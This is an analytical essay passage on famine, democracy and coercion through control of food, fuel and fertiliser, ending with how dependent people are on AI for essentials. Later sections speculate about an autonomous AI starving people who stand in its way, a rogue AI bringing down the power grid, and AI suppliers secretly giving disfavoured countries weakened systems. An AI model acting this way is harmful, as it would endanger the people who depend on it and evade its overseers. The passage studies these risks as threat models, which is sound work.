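Sen claims that no major famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with regular elections, opposition parties and a free press. In his account, newspapers report where people are going hungry, which officials might otherwise hide from the government, and elections give the government a reason to act. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze contrast China with India, which has had no major famine since independence in 1947. Peng's warning in 1959 stayed inside the party, whereas in India newspapers would have printed it and the opposition would have used it against the government.

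Besley and Burgess, in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, model this argument with a politician who helps people only to win votes. Poor voters can't observe how hard the politician works, but they reward help they know about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that poor families make up 40 percent of the electorate, half of them vote, and a flood hits one in ten. If only the flooded families learn whether the government helped, relief can win it the votes of 2 percent of the electorate. If newspapers also inform half of the other poor families, who may need help next time, relief can win it 11 percent. In the model, the government has a reason to help flooded families as long as their votes count, even if they aren't useful as workers.

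A study of 16 Indian states between 1958 and 1992 compared each state with itself over time. When food production fell by 10 percent, a state with median newspaper circulation handed out 1 percent more public food, and a state at the 75th percentile handed out 2.28 percent more. Newspapers in regional languages, which poor people could read and which covered local events, accounted for the effect, while English and Hindi papers made no clear difference. States also responded more where turnout was higher and elections were closer, and they distributed about 15 percent more food in election years and the years before them. A state's average income had no detectable effect.

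Besley and Burgess provide good evidence that politicians respond to voters who are paying attention, but only indirect evidence about famine. They measured relief, not deaths, and every state in their sample was a democracy, so their comparison can't show what a dictatorship would have done. The states' responses were also small compared with the falls in production that prompted them.

### Disputed exceptions

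Critics of Sen's claim point to several famines under elected governments. In the Indian state of Bihar, drought caused severe hunger in 1966–67, though scholars dispute how many people died. The governing party lost its majority in early 1967, and the new government soon declared a famine, which fits Sen's mechanism rather well. In Malawi in 2002, hundreds and perhaps thousands of people died after officials sold off the national grain reserve. In Niger in 2005, the elected president denied that there was a famine.

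Sudan in 1988 is the most damaging case for Sen's claim. It had an elected government and a fairly free press, and perhaps 250,000 people died of hunger in the south. Defenders of the claim can answer that Malawi's famine was small, or that Sudan was not a functioning democracy. They have a point about Sudan, where civil war had prevented voting in much of the south. But if a country is no longer considered a democracy whenever it has a famine, no evidence could count against the claim.

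A narrower claim fits the exceptions better, which is that elections protect people who can cast enough votes to affect whether the government that controls their food stays in power. Sudan's southerners could not do this, nor could the Irish poor or the Bengalis of 1943, whose government answered to a parliament in London.

The protection is also weaker against slow hunger. Drèze and Sen point out that India's democracy, which prevents famines, has tolerated chronic malnutrition that kills far more people over the years. Newspapers report a sudden disaster more readily than hunger that persists from year to year. If AI pushed wages down gradually, the result might resemble chronic malnutrition more than famine, and governments might feel little pressure to respond.

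### Gaza and Sudan since 2025

The most recent famines have occurred where armed forces controlled access to food. Israel controls the crossings through which nearly all of Gaza's food arrives, and people in Gaza can't vote in Israeli elections. They also haven't been able to remove their own rulers, because Hamas has held no election since it seized the territory in 2007.

In March 2025 Israel stopped all supplies from entering Gaza for about eleven weeks. That August the IPC, a UN-backed hunger monitor, found famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, and placed more than half a million people across the territory in Catastrophe, its worst category for households. Israel denied that there was a famine and accused Hamas of stealing aid.

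More food entered Gaza after a ceasefire in October 2025, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Two-thirds of Gaza May Face Acute Hunger by Year-end Despite Improvements* (2026) reports that malnutrition then fell significantly, especially among children. Associated Press' *Famine has ended in Gaza* (2026) reports that the famine was over by July 2026. Arab News' *Food insecurity has improved in Gaza, but the gains are fragile* (2026) reports that the IPC credited the improvement to less fighting and to Israel letting in more aid. Gaza's farms had not recovered in those months, so the speed of the improvement is strong evidence that blocked access had caused the famine.

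Hunger remains widespread in Gaza. Hürriyet Daily News' *1.4 mln people in Gaza may face severe food insecurity by year’s-end* reports that the IPC counted 1.2 million of Gaza's 2.1 million people as facing high levels of acute food insecurity from mid-April to June 2026, and that it forecasts 1.4 million through December. Aid agencies are cutting supplies because they lack money. Halabi (2026), in *'Severe conditions in Gaza'?*, reports that COGAT, the Israeli military body that coordinates aid, rejects the findings, citing the aid delivered and accusing the IPC of flawed methods. Delivery figures alone can't show whether people have enough to eat, because people must also be able to reach the food and afford it.

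Sudan's army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, have been at war since April 2023, and both have obstructed aid. The IPC found famine in a camp for displaced people in Darfur in 2024, and in two besieged cities, El Fasher and Kadugli, in November 2025. The Rapid Support Forces had surrounded El Fasher for about a year and a half before capturing it in October 2025.

Nearly 19.5 million people, two in five Sudanese, faced crisis levels of hunger or worse in May 2026. Associated Press' *Sudan’s famine risk worsened by conflict, draught and funding shortages, report says* (2026) puts 135,000 of them in the worst category. UN agencies warned in World Food Programme's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026) that severe malnutrition threatened the lives of more than 825,000 children. A later survey of two camps in South Darfur, reported in allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), found that 38 percent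 of children in one camp and 30.8 percent in the other were acutely malnourished, both above the IPC's 30 percent threshold for famine.

Both war and drought now contribute to hunger in Sudan. IPC's October alert, *SUDAN* (2026), describes severe drought across more than half the country, with failed crops and rising grain prices, on top of insecurity and a shortage of aid money. The Somoud Alliance, a coalition of Sudanese civilian politicians, blames the famine on the war, aid restrictions, displacement and ruined livelihoods rather than nature, according to allAfrica's *Famine in Sudan Is a Product of War, Not a Natural Disaster* (2026). That was a fair description of El Fasher in 2025, but it leaves out the current drought.

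Besiegers have a reason to starve a city, because hunger makes it easier to capture, but it is harder to prove that particular leaders acted on that reason. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister over the alleged use of starvation as a method of warfare, which Israel denies. Whether or not the hunger is deliberate, people inside a siege need somebody outside to force the road open.

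### Being needed did not save the peasants

Kulveit and colleagues, like Drago and Laine, argue that states have looked after people because they needed them. Soviet and Chinese leaders needed peasants more than most rulers have needed anyone. Farming produced about 40 percent of Soviet output in 1928 and employed about 80 percent of China's people. Both governments planned to leave farm workers enough food to work, but they let millions of them die.

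The famines also hurt the governments. In China, starving peasants ate their seed and grew too weak to farm, which helped to cut the next harvest. But a state that needs farmers can still manage after losing a million of them. The Soviet government sent extra tractors to the areas where many Ukrainians had lived, apparently to make up for the lost workers. Grain output there recovered by 1936, while the rural population still had not by 1939.

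Their importance to the economy may even have made Ukrainians less safe. Markevich and colleagues found that the link between Ukrainian population and deaths was stronger in places that mattered more for grain. They speculate that the leadership repressed Ukrainians because it had to control farming and because they resisted collectivisation more than other peasants did. If so, the government saw the peasants' leverage as a threat, and they did not have enough of it to stop the repression.

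This evidence shows that being needed by a ruler does not guarantee that people will be fed, though it can still help them. In 1960, China's leaders sent recently recruited factory workers back to their villages because they needed a harvest, and they eased many of their harshest farm policies for similar reasons. A ruler who did not need farmers would have had one less reason to ease those policies.

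### Which failures AI control makes likelier

None of these rulers used AI, so what follows is an inference from their reasons for failing.

Under delegated control, miscalculation seems the main danger, and China's quotas are the closest parallel. An automated system might allocate food by a forecast, classify complaints as attempts to cheat, and leave nobody with the authority to change the allocation. Chinese officials often needed more than a year to verify a harvest, whereas satellites, shop records and clinics could reveal hunger within days, so simple ignorance should become rarer. Choosing what to measure is a harder problem, because a system that counts tons delivered could meet every target while people who can't reach the depots starve. If a single system supplies everybody, no rival supplier could make up for its mistakes.

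Owner control makes neglect like that in the Irish famine more likely. The owners could know exactly who was hungry and have ample means to help, yet still think someone else should pay. Owner control also makes deliberate starvation easier. Soviet planners probably punished Ukrainians as a group partly because they couldn't tell which individuals would resist. An owner with detailed records of every household could cut off only those it expected to resist, which might kill fewer people but would frighten many more into obedience.

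Under autonomous control, an AI system with no interest in people could neglect them, or deliberately starve them if they stood in its way. History provides the least evidence about this case. In Besley and Burgess's model, politicians respond to hunger because they might lose office, but an AI system that held the farms itself would not face that risk.

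## Does control of supply give power over those who depend on it?

A government that lets its own people go hungry may lose an election, but a foreign supplier doesn't answer to the people who depend on it. Whoever sells a country its food or fuel can threaten to stop unless the country makes concessions. Suppliers have tried this often enough that we have some idea of when it works.

### Hirschman's account of dependence

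In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman used Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours to explain how ordinary trade creates political influence. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's. Either government could have stopped the trade, but doing so would have ruined Bulgarian farmers and barely inconvenienced Germany. Bulgaria's government therefore had a reason to keep Germany content even without a threat.

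Hirschman called this power the "influence effect". It is greater the more the weaker side gains from the trade and the longer that side would need to find a substitute. He distinguished it from the "supply effect", the strength a country gets from the goods themselves. Writing on interest.co.nz, the economist Barry Eichengreen sees the supply effect today in countries that stockpile rare earths and shift their trade towards friendly partners.

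The damage a cut-off does depends on whether other suppliers exist, how long it takes to switch to them, how much the buyer has stored, and how badly the supplier needs the buyer. Suppose a country gets a share *a* of its grain from one supplier, can replace a fraction *r* of that at once, and needs *t* months to replace the rest. To avoid a shortage, it needs stocks equal to roughly *a*(1 − *r*)*t* months of normal consumption. If *a* is 0.4, *r* is 0.5 and *t* is 6, that comes to 1.2 months. If nobody else can supply anything for a year, *r* is 0 and *t* is 12, and it comes to 4.8 months. A supplier that needs the money may give in sooner. If it can hold out for only *h* months, and *h* is less than *t*, the buyer needs only *a*(1 − *r*)*h* months of stocks.

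### Food aid to India, 1965 to 1967

In the 1960s India bought American wheat on easy terms under Public Law 480, a programme for disposing of surplus crops. During the shortage of 1966–67 it received 8.1 million tons in one year, according to Bengal Gazette's *How U.S. Foreign Policy Forever Changed the Bengali Diet* (2026). That is enough to give about 44 million people half a kilogram of grain a day for a year. India had few stocks of its own. When asked about them, an Indian official answered, "Our reserves are in the grain elevators in Kansas," according to The Globalist.

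President Johnson put India on a "short tether", approving food for a few months at a time. He wanted India to invest more in farming, because its needs were growing beyond what the United States could supply, and he wanted its prime minister, Indira Gandhi, to stop criticising the Vietnam War. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on Johnson's telephone calls of November 1966 describes him rejecting advice to send more grain. He complained about Gandhi's foreign policy and said the least India could do before an American election was "quit kicking us". By then the American grain surplus was gone, so the United States lost little by holding grain back.

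India had asked for another 2 million tons in August. In January, with the drought in its second year, it expected only about 400,000 tons from the United States, Canada and Australia together. Time reported that Johnson then released 900,000 tons, enough to keep food moving until March.

India gave way on economic policy. It promised more money for farming and fertiliser, and in June 1966 it devalued the rupee by more than a third. In *Blackmail Again*, an article from the time reprinted in 2007, the Indian journalist Chakravartty called the devaluation a surrender of sovereignty and attacked the American demand that India also abolish its restrictions on moving grain between regions. But Gandhi kept criticising the war.

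The farm reforms were the easier concession because many Indian officials already wanted them. The American ambassador, Bowles, reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in India to the White House* (September 1965) that these officials were determined to make India self-supporting in grain by 1971. Open pressure also made it harder for Gandhi to agree to anything. Johnson's adviser Rostow warned in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant* (1966) that her opponents would accuse her of selling India's dignity, but Johnson still delayed the grain.

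India's wheat harvest then doubled, from about 11 million tons in 1966–67 to nearly 24 million in 1970–71, and India stopped taking the aid at the end of 1971. Johnson's pressure for farm reform had helped end the dependence that gave him influence.

### The grain embargo on the Soviet Union, 1980

In January 1980, after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, President Carter cancelled the sale of 17 million tons of grain to the Soviet Union but let another 8 million tons go ahead because of an earlier agreement. The embargo's stated purpose was to deprive Soviet livestock of feed, but the Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Grain Embargo* argues that its objectives were ambiguous from the start.

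CIA's *USSR* (1981) compares the imports that analysts had expected before the embargo with what arrived.

| Soviet grain imports, millions of tons | Expected for 1979–80 | Actual, 1979–80 | Forecast for 1980–81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.9 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| Argentina | 3.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Canada | 2.4 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Australia | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Others | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| Total | 36.0 | 27.6 | 34.1 |

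Argentina refused to join the embargo. The other exporters promised to hold their sales to "traditional" levels, which in practice meant at least as high as in any previous year. The Soviet Union therefore replaced about half of the missing grain within months. Losing the rest would have cut the supply of feed by about 8 percent, but the government used its stocks and held the fall to 2 percent. Meat production fell by 3 percent, partly because of a terrible harvest. One expert quoted by Agri-Pulse concluded that the embargo probably raised Soviet costs but "didn't make them go hungry".

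Soviet ports limited imports more than foreign supply did. Large ships could not load fully in Argentina's shallow harbours, so carrying the same quantity of grain took about twice as many ships. The Soviet Union could also use its grain stocks only once, and after a second bad harvest in 1980 it depended on imports more than before.

The Soviet Union conceded nothing in response to the 1980 U.S. embargo on agricultural exports, and its troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989. The United States spent about $2.2 billion compensating for the disrupted sales, and President Reagan ended the embargo in April 1981. *Effects on the USSR of the 1980 U.S. Embargo on Agricultural Exports* (Zeimetz, 1987) found that American exporters immediately lost a large share of the Soviet market. farmdoc daily (2018) notes that this was the fourth American embargo or moratorium on crop exports in seven years,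 and suggests that together they did more damage than any one of them.

### The oil embargo of 1973

In October 1973, while Egypt and Syria were at war with Israel, Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped shipping to the United States and the Netherlands. They demanded that Israel leave the land it had occupied in 1967. The cuts removed about 4.4 million barrels a day, or some 7 percent of world output, and the official price of Gulf oil rose from about $3 a barrel to $11.65 by January.

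American farmers lost money from the grain embargo, but the oil producers gained from theirs. A producer that sells a quarter less at almost four times the price earns nearly three times as much, so it can afford to wait.

The producers had less control over which countries went short. Oil companies rerouted their tankers, which spread the shortage across all importers, and the Netherlands suffered little more than its neighbours. Within weeks Japan and the European Community publicly called on Israel to withdraw. Israel pulled back from the Suez Canal in early 1974 under an American-brokered agreement but kept most of the land. The producers lifted the embargo on the United States in March without getting their main demand.

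Importers then prepared for another supply cut. In 1974 they founded the International Energy Agency, which now requires members to hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of net imports. They also drilled in the North Sea and built nuclear power stations. OPEC, the exporters' cartel, produced about half of the world's oil in 1973 but under a third by 1985.

### Russia's gas cuts from 2021

In 2021 Russia supplied about 45 percent of the European Union's gas imports. That autumn Gazprom, the Russian state exporter, let its European storage sites run low and sold little beyond its long-term contracts. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia demanded payment in roubles and cut off Poland, Bulgaria and other countries whose companies refused. By September it had shut Nord Stream, the main pipeline to Germany, and said full supplies would resume only if the West lifted sanctions.

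Several large gas companies accepted a version of the rouble payments, but the EU kept its sanctions and went on arming Ukraine. It filled its storage to about 95 percent by November and imported far more liquefied natural gas (LNG). Its people and factories used nearly a fifth less gas that winter than usual. Germany opened its first floating LNG terminal within ten months of the invasion. By 2023 Russia's share of EU gas imports was about 15 percent, and Gazprom reported its first annual loss in more than two decades.

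Europe kept itself supplied with gas at great expense. The wholesale price rose from about €20 a megawatt-hour in early 2021 to briefly more than €300 in August 2022. *The Economist* estimated that high energy prices caused about 68,000 additional deaths across Europe the following winter. European buyers also outbid poorer ones. Pakistan asked for offers of LNG in July 2022 and got none, and Bangladesh stopped buying at the daily market price and rationed electricity. In Sen's terms, Europe's wealth allowed it to shift much of the entitlement failure to poorer people.

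### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, after its war with the United States began on 28 February 2026. In 2024 the strait carried up to 30 percent of the world's fertiliser trade, 20 percent of its liquefied natural gas and 27 percent of its traded oil, according to CGIAR. The Food Security Portal calculates that the closure blocked exports from plants that can ship about 21 million tons of urea, a nitrogen fertiliser, each year. By the end of April the world price of urea had roughly doubled, and the price of a common phosphate fertiliser had risen by about 35 percent, according to the OPEC Fund.

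In nearly nine months, control of the Strait of Hormuz has brought Iran offers but no settlement. Iran wants the United States to lift its blockade of Iranian trade, and the United States wants free passage for ships. An interim agreement in June collapsed in July. In August, Al-Monitor's *Iran-Oman deal over Hormuz takes shape as war-weary US looks on* (2026) reported that the US government seemed ready to let Iran and Oman manage the strait. By September, neither side wanted to be the first to give up its leverage, according to MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026). On 24 November, Euronews' *Iran orders Hormuz shut 'further' as Qatar seeks to revive peace talks* (2026) reported that Iran was tightening the closure.

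Buyers found other sources for some fertilisers much faster than for others. The Middle East supplies 40 to 50 percent of seaborne urea, according to War on the Rocks. Yet MarineLink's *Fertilizer Shipments Should Bounce Back with U.S.-Iran Deal* (2026) reports that world urea shipments were down by only 12 percent in mid-June, and that the price had eased after China allowed more exports. Phosphate shipments had fallen by 28 percent and sulphur shipments by 30 percent. Morocco and China are big phosphate exporters, but they helped little because they depended on the same strait for the imported sulphur they use to make phosphates.

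IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026) found that by September nitrogen prices were returning to pre-war levels while phosphate remained scarce. Rahman's *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies* (2026) reported that fall at the end of October, so the Gulf was still exporting very little. Cheaper nitrogen could therefore mean that other producers had filled the gap, or that poor farmers had stopped buying. Prices alone don't show which happened, just as they didn't show the famine in Wollo.

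The heaviest users of Gulf nitrogen are farmers in South Asia, Africa and Latin America, who have no say in the war. Fertiliser that arrives after the growing season comes too late for the crop, and hunger follows months later. S&P Global's *Strait of Hormuz closure may trigger 'severe' food price crisis* (2026) reported that in May the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization warned of a "severe" food price crisis within six to twelve months. That period runs until May 2027, so it is too early to judge the warning.

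### When coercion worked

| Buyer | Other suppliers | Time to switch | Stocks | Supplier's need for the buyer | What the buyer gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1965–67 | Few | About five years | Almost none | Low | Economic policy, but little on Vietnam |
| Oil importers, 1973 | Few | Years | Limited | Low while prices were high | Public statements |
| Soviet Union, 1980 | Many | Months | Large | High | Nothing |
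| EU, 2022 | Several, at a high price | One to two winters | Nearly full by November | High | Some payments in roubles |
| Fertiliser importers, 2026 | Many for nitrogen, few for sulphur | Months for nitrogen, longer for phosphate | Small | Low, since Iran sells little of what it blocks | Iran's demands are on the US |

India was the weakest buyer on every count and made the largest concessions. It changed its exchange rate and farm policy under pressure, but refused to drop a foreign policy it cared about. In a 1985 book comparing the Indian and Soviet cases, the political scientist Paarlberg concluded that both showed how hard it is to use food as a weapon. That is right about the Soviet Union but understates how much India conceded.

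Open embargoes probably make suppliers look less powerful than they are. A buyer as dependent as Bulgaria may do what its supplier wants without being told, which leaves no crisis for historians to study. Suppliers tend to carry out threats against buyers who think, often correctly, that they can cope without the supplies.

Suppliers that used their leverage tended to lose it, because buyers who had a few years to react found substitutes. A supplier of AI would keep its power longer if customers couldn't find another supplier in time, or if it could make finding one harder.

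### If AI companies cut off a country

Carvalho warns that AI companies could "launch the equivalent of national strikes" against countries. Where AI does most of the thinking work, withdrawing it would be like every office worker in the country walking out at once. Carvalho adds that companies could give disfavoured customers a weakened system, which those customers would struggle to prove. This would be much harder to notice than a missing grain ship.

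Carvalho expects dependence to deepen through the hold-up problem. Suppose a flour mill replaces staff who cost 100 coins a month with AI that costs 30. Once the staff have gone, the AI supplier can raise its price to nearly 100 coins before rehiring becomes cheaper. If the former staff have moved away or forgotten the work, the supplier can charge even more. With each year the mill goes without staff, switching back to them would take longer.

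The supply of AI is already concentrated. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google received about 60 percent of the world's spending on rented cloud computing, and American and Chinese companies made nearly all the leading AI models. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made most of the advanced chips the models run on. A customer who switches to another model may therefore still depend on the same cloud company or the same chips, just as Morocco's phosphate makers still depended on Gulf sulphur.

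### How quickly users can switch

Carvalho also sets out the opposite case, in which AI becomes cheap to build and run. He thought this more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 is an *open-weight* model, meaning that anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own machines. If every country could run its own AI, threats to deny service would be less effective.

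India's wheat stock would have lasted weeks, but using an open-weight model doesn't deplete it. Once downloaded, it works for as long as its owner has electricity and chips, and chips can last for years. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A model a few months behind would probably be good enough to schedule food deliveries or balance a water supply.

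Recent cut-offs suggest that users can replace simple services within days. When OpenAI announced in June 2024 that it would block access from China, Chinese rivals offered almost immediately to take over its customers. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, a coding software company, less than a week's notice before withdrawing most of its direct access to Claude models. Windsurf carried on with other models. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara moved its email to an Indian provider and went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within about ten days. Nayara had an advantage because Microsoft had a large Indian business to protect.

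The software that runs an institution is much harder to replace than an email account or a coding assistant. The British bank TSB spent more than two years preparing to move its accounts to a new system in 2018, and the move still left up to 1.9 million customers locked out.

These cases also involved one customer, or one country, at a time. If a major supplier stopped serving everyone, all its customers would need replacement computing power at once. Suppose it has 40 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, its rivals have the other 60 percent, and all of them run at 85 percent of capacity. The lost work would amount to 34 percent of world capacity, and the rivals' spare capacity to only 9 percent, enough for about a quarter of the lost work. Rich customers would probably get that quarter, as Europe got the LNG. Countries with their own chips and open-weight models would be safer than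 those renting both, but Carvalho points out that governments might restrict open models for security reasons.

### A supplier that needs nothing

An AI company that depends on its customers' payments is in much the same position as Gazprom because it loses money every month of a cut-off. Unlike any of the historical suppliers, a company, state or AI system whose machines already produced everything it wanted would lose nothing by waiting. In the formula, *h* would have no limit, and the buyers' safety would depend entirely on their stocks and how fast they could switch.

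Such a supplier might also want nothing from the people who depend on it. Johnson wanted reforms and Russia wanted sanctions lifted, so the people cut off could at least consider conceding. If people have nothing the supplier wants, they can't end the cut-off that way, and the danger is neglect instead of coercion. Countries with something the supplier still wants would be in a stronger position. Carvalho thinks that developing countries could have little bargaining power apart from critical resources such as rare minerals, though a supplier with an automated army might take those without bargaining.

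People would have more time to respond to the loss of some essentials than others. A country with three months of grain in store has time to look for another supplier. Electricity grids can store only a few hours' supply. If the AI that balanced a grid stopped and a replacement took two weeks to install, the lights and water pumps would go off unless people could still run the grid themselves.

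## Could people feed themselves without the AI systems?

People can take back a task more easily if they never entirely gave it up. In 2026 they still do most of the work of producing and distributing essentials, and AI mostly advises them.

How much farmers depend on AI systems varies with whether the systems give advice or run equipment, and with who owns them. A farmer who follows an app's suggestion about when to sow can ignore it next year. If the tractor drives itself, working without the AI requires somebody who can still drive. If a company owns the tractor's software and the records of the field, the farmer may also need the company's permission to use them.

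### How much AI runs now

According to the US Department of Agriculture, 70 percent of large American crop farms used machines that steer themselves by satellite in 2023. Someone usually sits in the cab, though, and the steering needs little AI. John Deere's camera-guided sprayers, which use machine learning to tell weeds from crops, covered about 5 million acres in 2025, under 2 percent of the cropland Americans harvest. Deere also sells equipment that lets a tractor till a field with nobody aboard.

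Warehouses are more automated. Amazon had a million robots by mid-2025 and an AI model to route them, though most move parcels, not food. Groceries have been harder to automate profitably. In November 2025 the American supermarket chain Kroger announced it would close three of its robotic warehouses and fill more online orders from its shops, where people pick items off the shelves.

Software has matched supply to demand on electricity grids from second to second for decades, mostly by fixed rules that engineers wrote. Operators use AI mainly to forecast demand, wind and sunshine, and to plan new connections. People in control rooms still make the decisions in an emergency.

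These figures could overstate how independent people are. A farmer who accepts every recommendation is letting the software decide, even if a survey classifies it as an adviser.

### What farmers lose when they leave

The International Panel of Experts on Sustainable Food Systems (IPES-Food), a think tank that campaigns for small-scale and ecological farming, warns that farmers are passing decisions to "distant algorithms" and may lose their own knowledge (summary reprinted in IDEASS, *Head in the Cloud*, 2026). Its February 2026 report describes an alliance between farm suppliers and technology companies. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba provide the cloud platforms and decision tools that seed, chemical and machinery firms build into their products, according to a European Commission summary (Knowledge4Policy, *Head In The Cloud*, 2026).

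The report's lead author, Lim Li Ching, says in *Big tech ‘leave poor farmers sidelined’ in AI revolution* (2026) that once farmers have joined a company's digital system, they can't easily leave without losing their data and the tools they use to make decisions. Carvalho described the same hold-up problem in offices. A spokesperson for Bayer, which sells seeds, pesticides and farm software, replied that farmers are free to choose their technology, but farmers who choose a system freely may still find it hard to leave.

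Swanson, Curtis and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, are more hopeful. In *Guided Agriculture* (2026), which Google's charitable arm funded, they point out that a human farm adviser may be responsible for thousands of farmers. An app could give many of them their first tailored advice, and software that adds to a farmer's knowledge doesn't take away the ability to farm without it. But in *AI to Fight World Hunger* (2026), Swanson and colleagues also warn that farmers could lose control of their data, and they list lost skills among the harms of earlier mechanisation.

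The Committee on World Food Security, a UN forum, debated AI in October 2026. Alliance Bioversity International - CIAT's *Who decides what AI does to our food?* reports that participants found good evidence for a few uses, such as forecasting yields and spotting pests, but much less evidence that AI improves diets. Early-warning models predicted climate shocks reasonably well but largely missed hunger caused by conflict. Digital tools worked best where people already had skills, connections and institutions they trusted.

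For now, dependence on farm software threatens farmers' incomes and independence much more than anyone's survival. A farmer who loses an app still has the field and the seed, and usually remembers how to use them. The danger to survival grows if the next generation never learns to farm without the software.

### When the software stopped

In 2022 Asaf Tzachor, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, complained that hardly anybody had asked what could go wrong if farms adopted AI quickly. Two later failures, neither caused by AI, give some idea of the risks.

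In May 2024 a solar storm disrupted satellite positioning for parts of two days, at the height of corn planting in the American Midwest. Many farmers stopped their tractors. They could have steered by hand, but an equipment dealer warned that the rows might not be where the maps showed them when machines returned to spray or harvest. The delay did little harm because the signal came back over the weekend. If the outage had continued, farmers would have had to plant less precisely, as their parents did every year.

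In June 2025 United Natural Foods, a large American grocery wholesaler and the main supplier of the Whole Foods chain, discovered intruders in its computers and shut down its network. Some shops had bare shelves within days, although the company's warehouses remained full of food. Staff managed some deliveries without the software, but the company took about three weeks to restore its main systems and expected to lose $350 million to $400 million in sales. Customers could still buy food elsewhere, but that protection would disappear if every wholesaler used the same failed system.

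### If the power stayed off

In *Eight ways to feed ourselves if rogue AI destroys modern agriculture* (2026), the engineer Joshua Pearce considers a much worse case, in which a hostile AI causes a long failure of the electricity grid. Økologisk Nu's *Here are eight ways we can feed ourselves* (2026), a Danish reprint of the article, gives the order in which he expects food production to fail.

| Time without power | What fails | Why |
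|---|---|---|
| Hours, in hot weather | Poultry and pig houses | Fans and automatic feeders stop |
| Days | Milk, meat and fresh vegetables | Refrigeration stops |
| Days to weeks | Tractors and harvesters | Fuel depots can't pump fuel |
| The rest of the season | Irrigated crops and damp grain | Water pumps and grain dryers stop |
| The next season | Crop yields, by 30 to 50 percent | Factories make no nitrogen fertiliser |

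Mills, railway signals and card payments would fail too, so a town could go hungry even with wheat in the fields of the next county. In Sen's terms this is a response failure, and sending people money wouldn't help because suppliers couldn't respond to the extra demand.

Pearce's first remedies are quick because they use existing food. People could eat the grain that now goes to animals and stop turning crops into fuel and alcohol. Pearce estimates that the American crops used for alcohol could feed 425 million people. That number must include fuel ethanol, since alcoholic drinks provide under 4 percent of American calories, so adding it to the savings from ending biofuels would count the ethanol twice.

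It is less clear that a hostile AI would choose to bring down the whole grid. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists electricity, data centres, networks, factories and robots among the things an AI needs to survive. An AI that brought down the grid would put itself at risk unless it had its own power stations. It might do better to keep the grid running and choose who gets the electricity. But solar storms or people trying to stop an AI could also cause a long power failure, so the question of how people would eat remains.

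### Farming without industry

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how harvests worldwide would change without an electricity grid. It uses maps of current yields to measure how yields vary with fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, after allowing for climate and soil. It then sets these inputs to the levels farmers would have without a grid. It assumes that in the first year farmers still have fuel and about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides, and that after that they have only manure, draught animals and water that flows without a pump.

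| Fall in yield | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |

The losses are largest where farming is most industrial. North American yields fall by almost 48 percent in the later years and parts of Central Europe lose up to 75 percent, while Africa loses about 26 percent on average. Africa's losses are smaller partly because its yields are already low.

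Moersdorf and colleagues think they have probably underestimated the damage, because they had no worldwide data on improved seed varieties. Farmers have to buy hybrid seed every year because seed saved from a hybrid crop yields less. The model also predicts that rice would grow better without pesticides, which suggests that some of the effects it estimates for individual inputs are chance patterns in the data. Its estimate of the total fall in yields is more reliable than its estimate of how much each input contributes.

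Even so, the United States could grow enough food on a modest area of land. This estimate is for 332 million people each eating 2,100 kilocalories of corn a day, at 3,650 kilocalories a kilogram, with 13 percent of the food wasted. The last column follows Moersdorf and colleagues in assuming that one draught animal can work five hectares.

| Corn yield, tonnes per hectare | What it represents | Land needed, millions of hectares | Land per person | Draught animals needed |
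|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.1 | The harvest of 2021 | 7 | 220 m² | None, with tractors |
| 5.8 | A fall of 48% | 14 | 420 m² | 2.8 million |
| 2.8 | A fall of 75% | 29 | 870 m² | 5.8 million |
| 1.6 | The early twentieth century | 50 | 1,500 m² | 10 million |

Americans harvest about 35 million hectares of corn and a similar area of soybeans, so the problem in all of these rows would be animals rather than land. The country has over 90 million cattle and several million horses, but hardly any of them have ever pulled a plough, and few farms own a plough that an animal could pull. In the first winter, hungry people would also want to eat the cattle they needed for farm work.

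Many other countries have no such surplus of land. Suppose a country grows exactly the calories it needs, mostly as rice, and has four months of food in store. If yields fall by 35 percent, it loses a little over four months' food a year, and its stores run out before the second year begins.

### Food without farmland

The opposite disaster would destroy crops but leave the power on. Pearce and the engineer David Denkenberger wrote a book about feeding everyone through such catastrophes, which they discuss in the Future of Life Institute's *Feeding Everyone in a Global Catastrophe with Dave Denkenberger & Joshua Pearce* (2019). Denkenberger also works with the research group Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, whose *Food Without Agriculture* claims that factories could in principle supply all the calories the world needs, and most of the nutrients, from materials such as wood, natural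 gas and carbon dioxide.

In *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, Richards (2025) asked whether the United States could build those factories before its stored food ran out. In the paper's scenario, every crop dies at once, nothing grows outdoors again, and foreign trade stops, but the grid and industry keep working.

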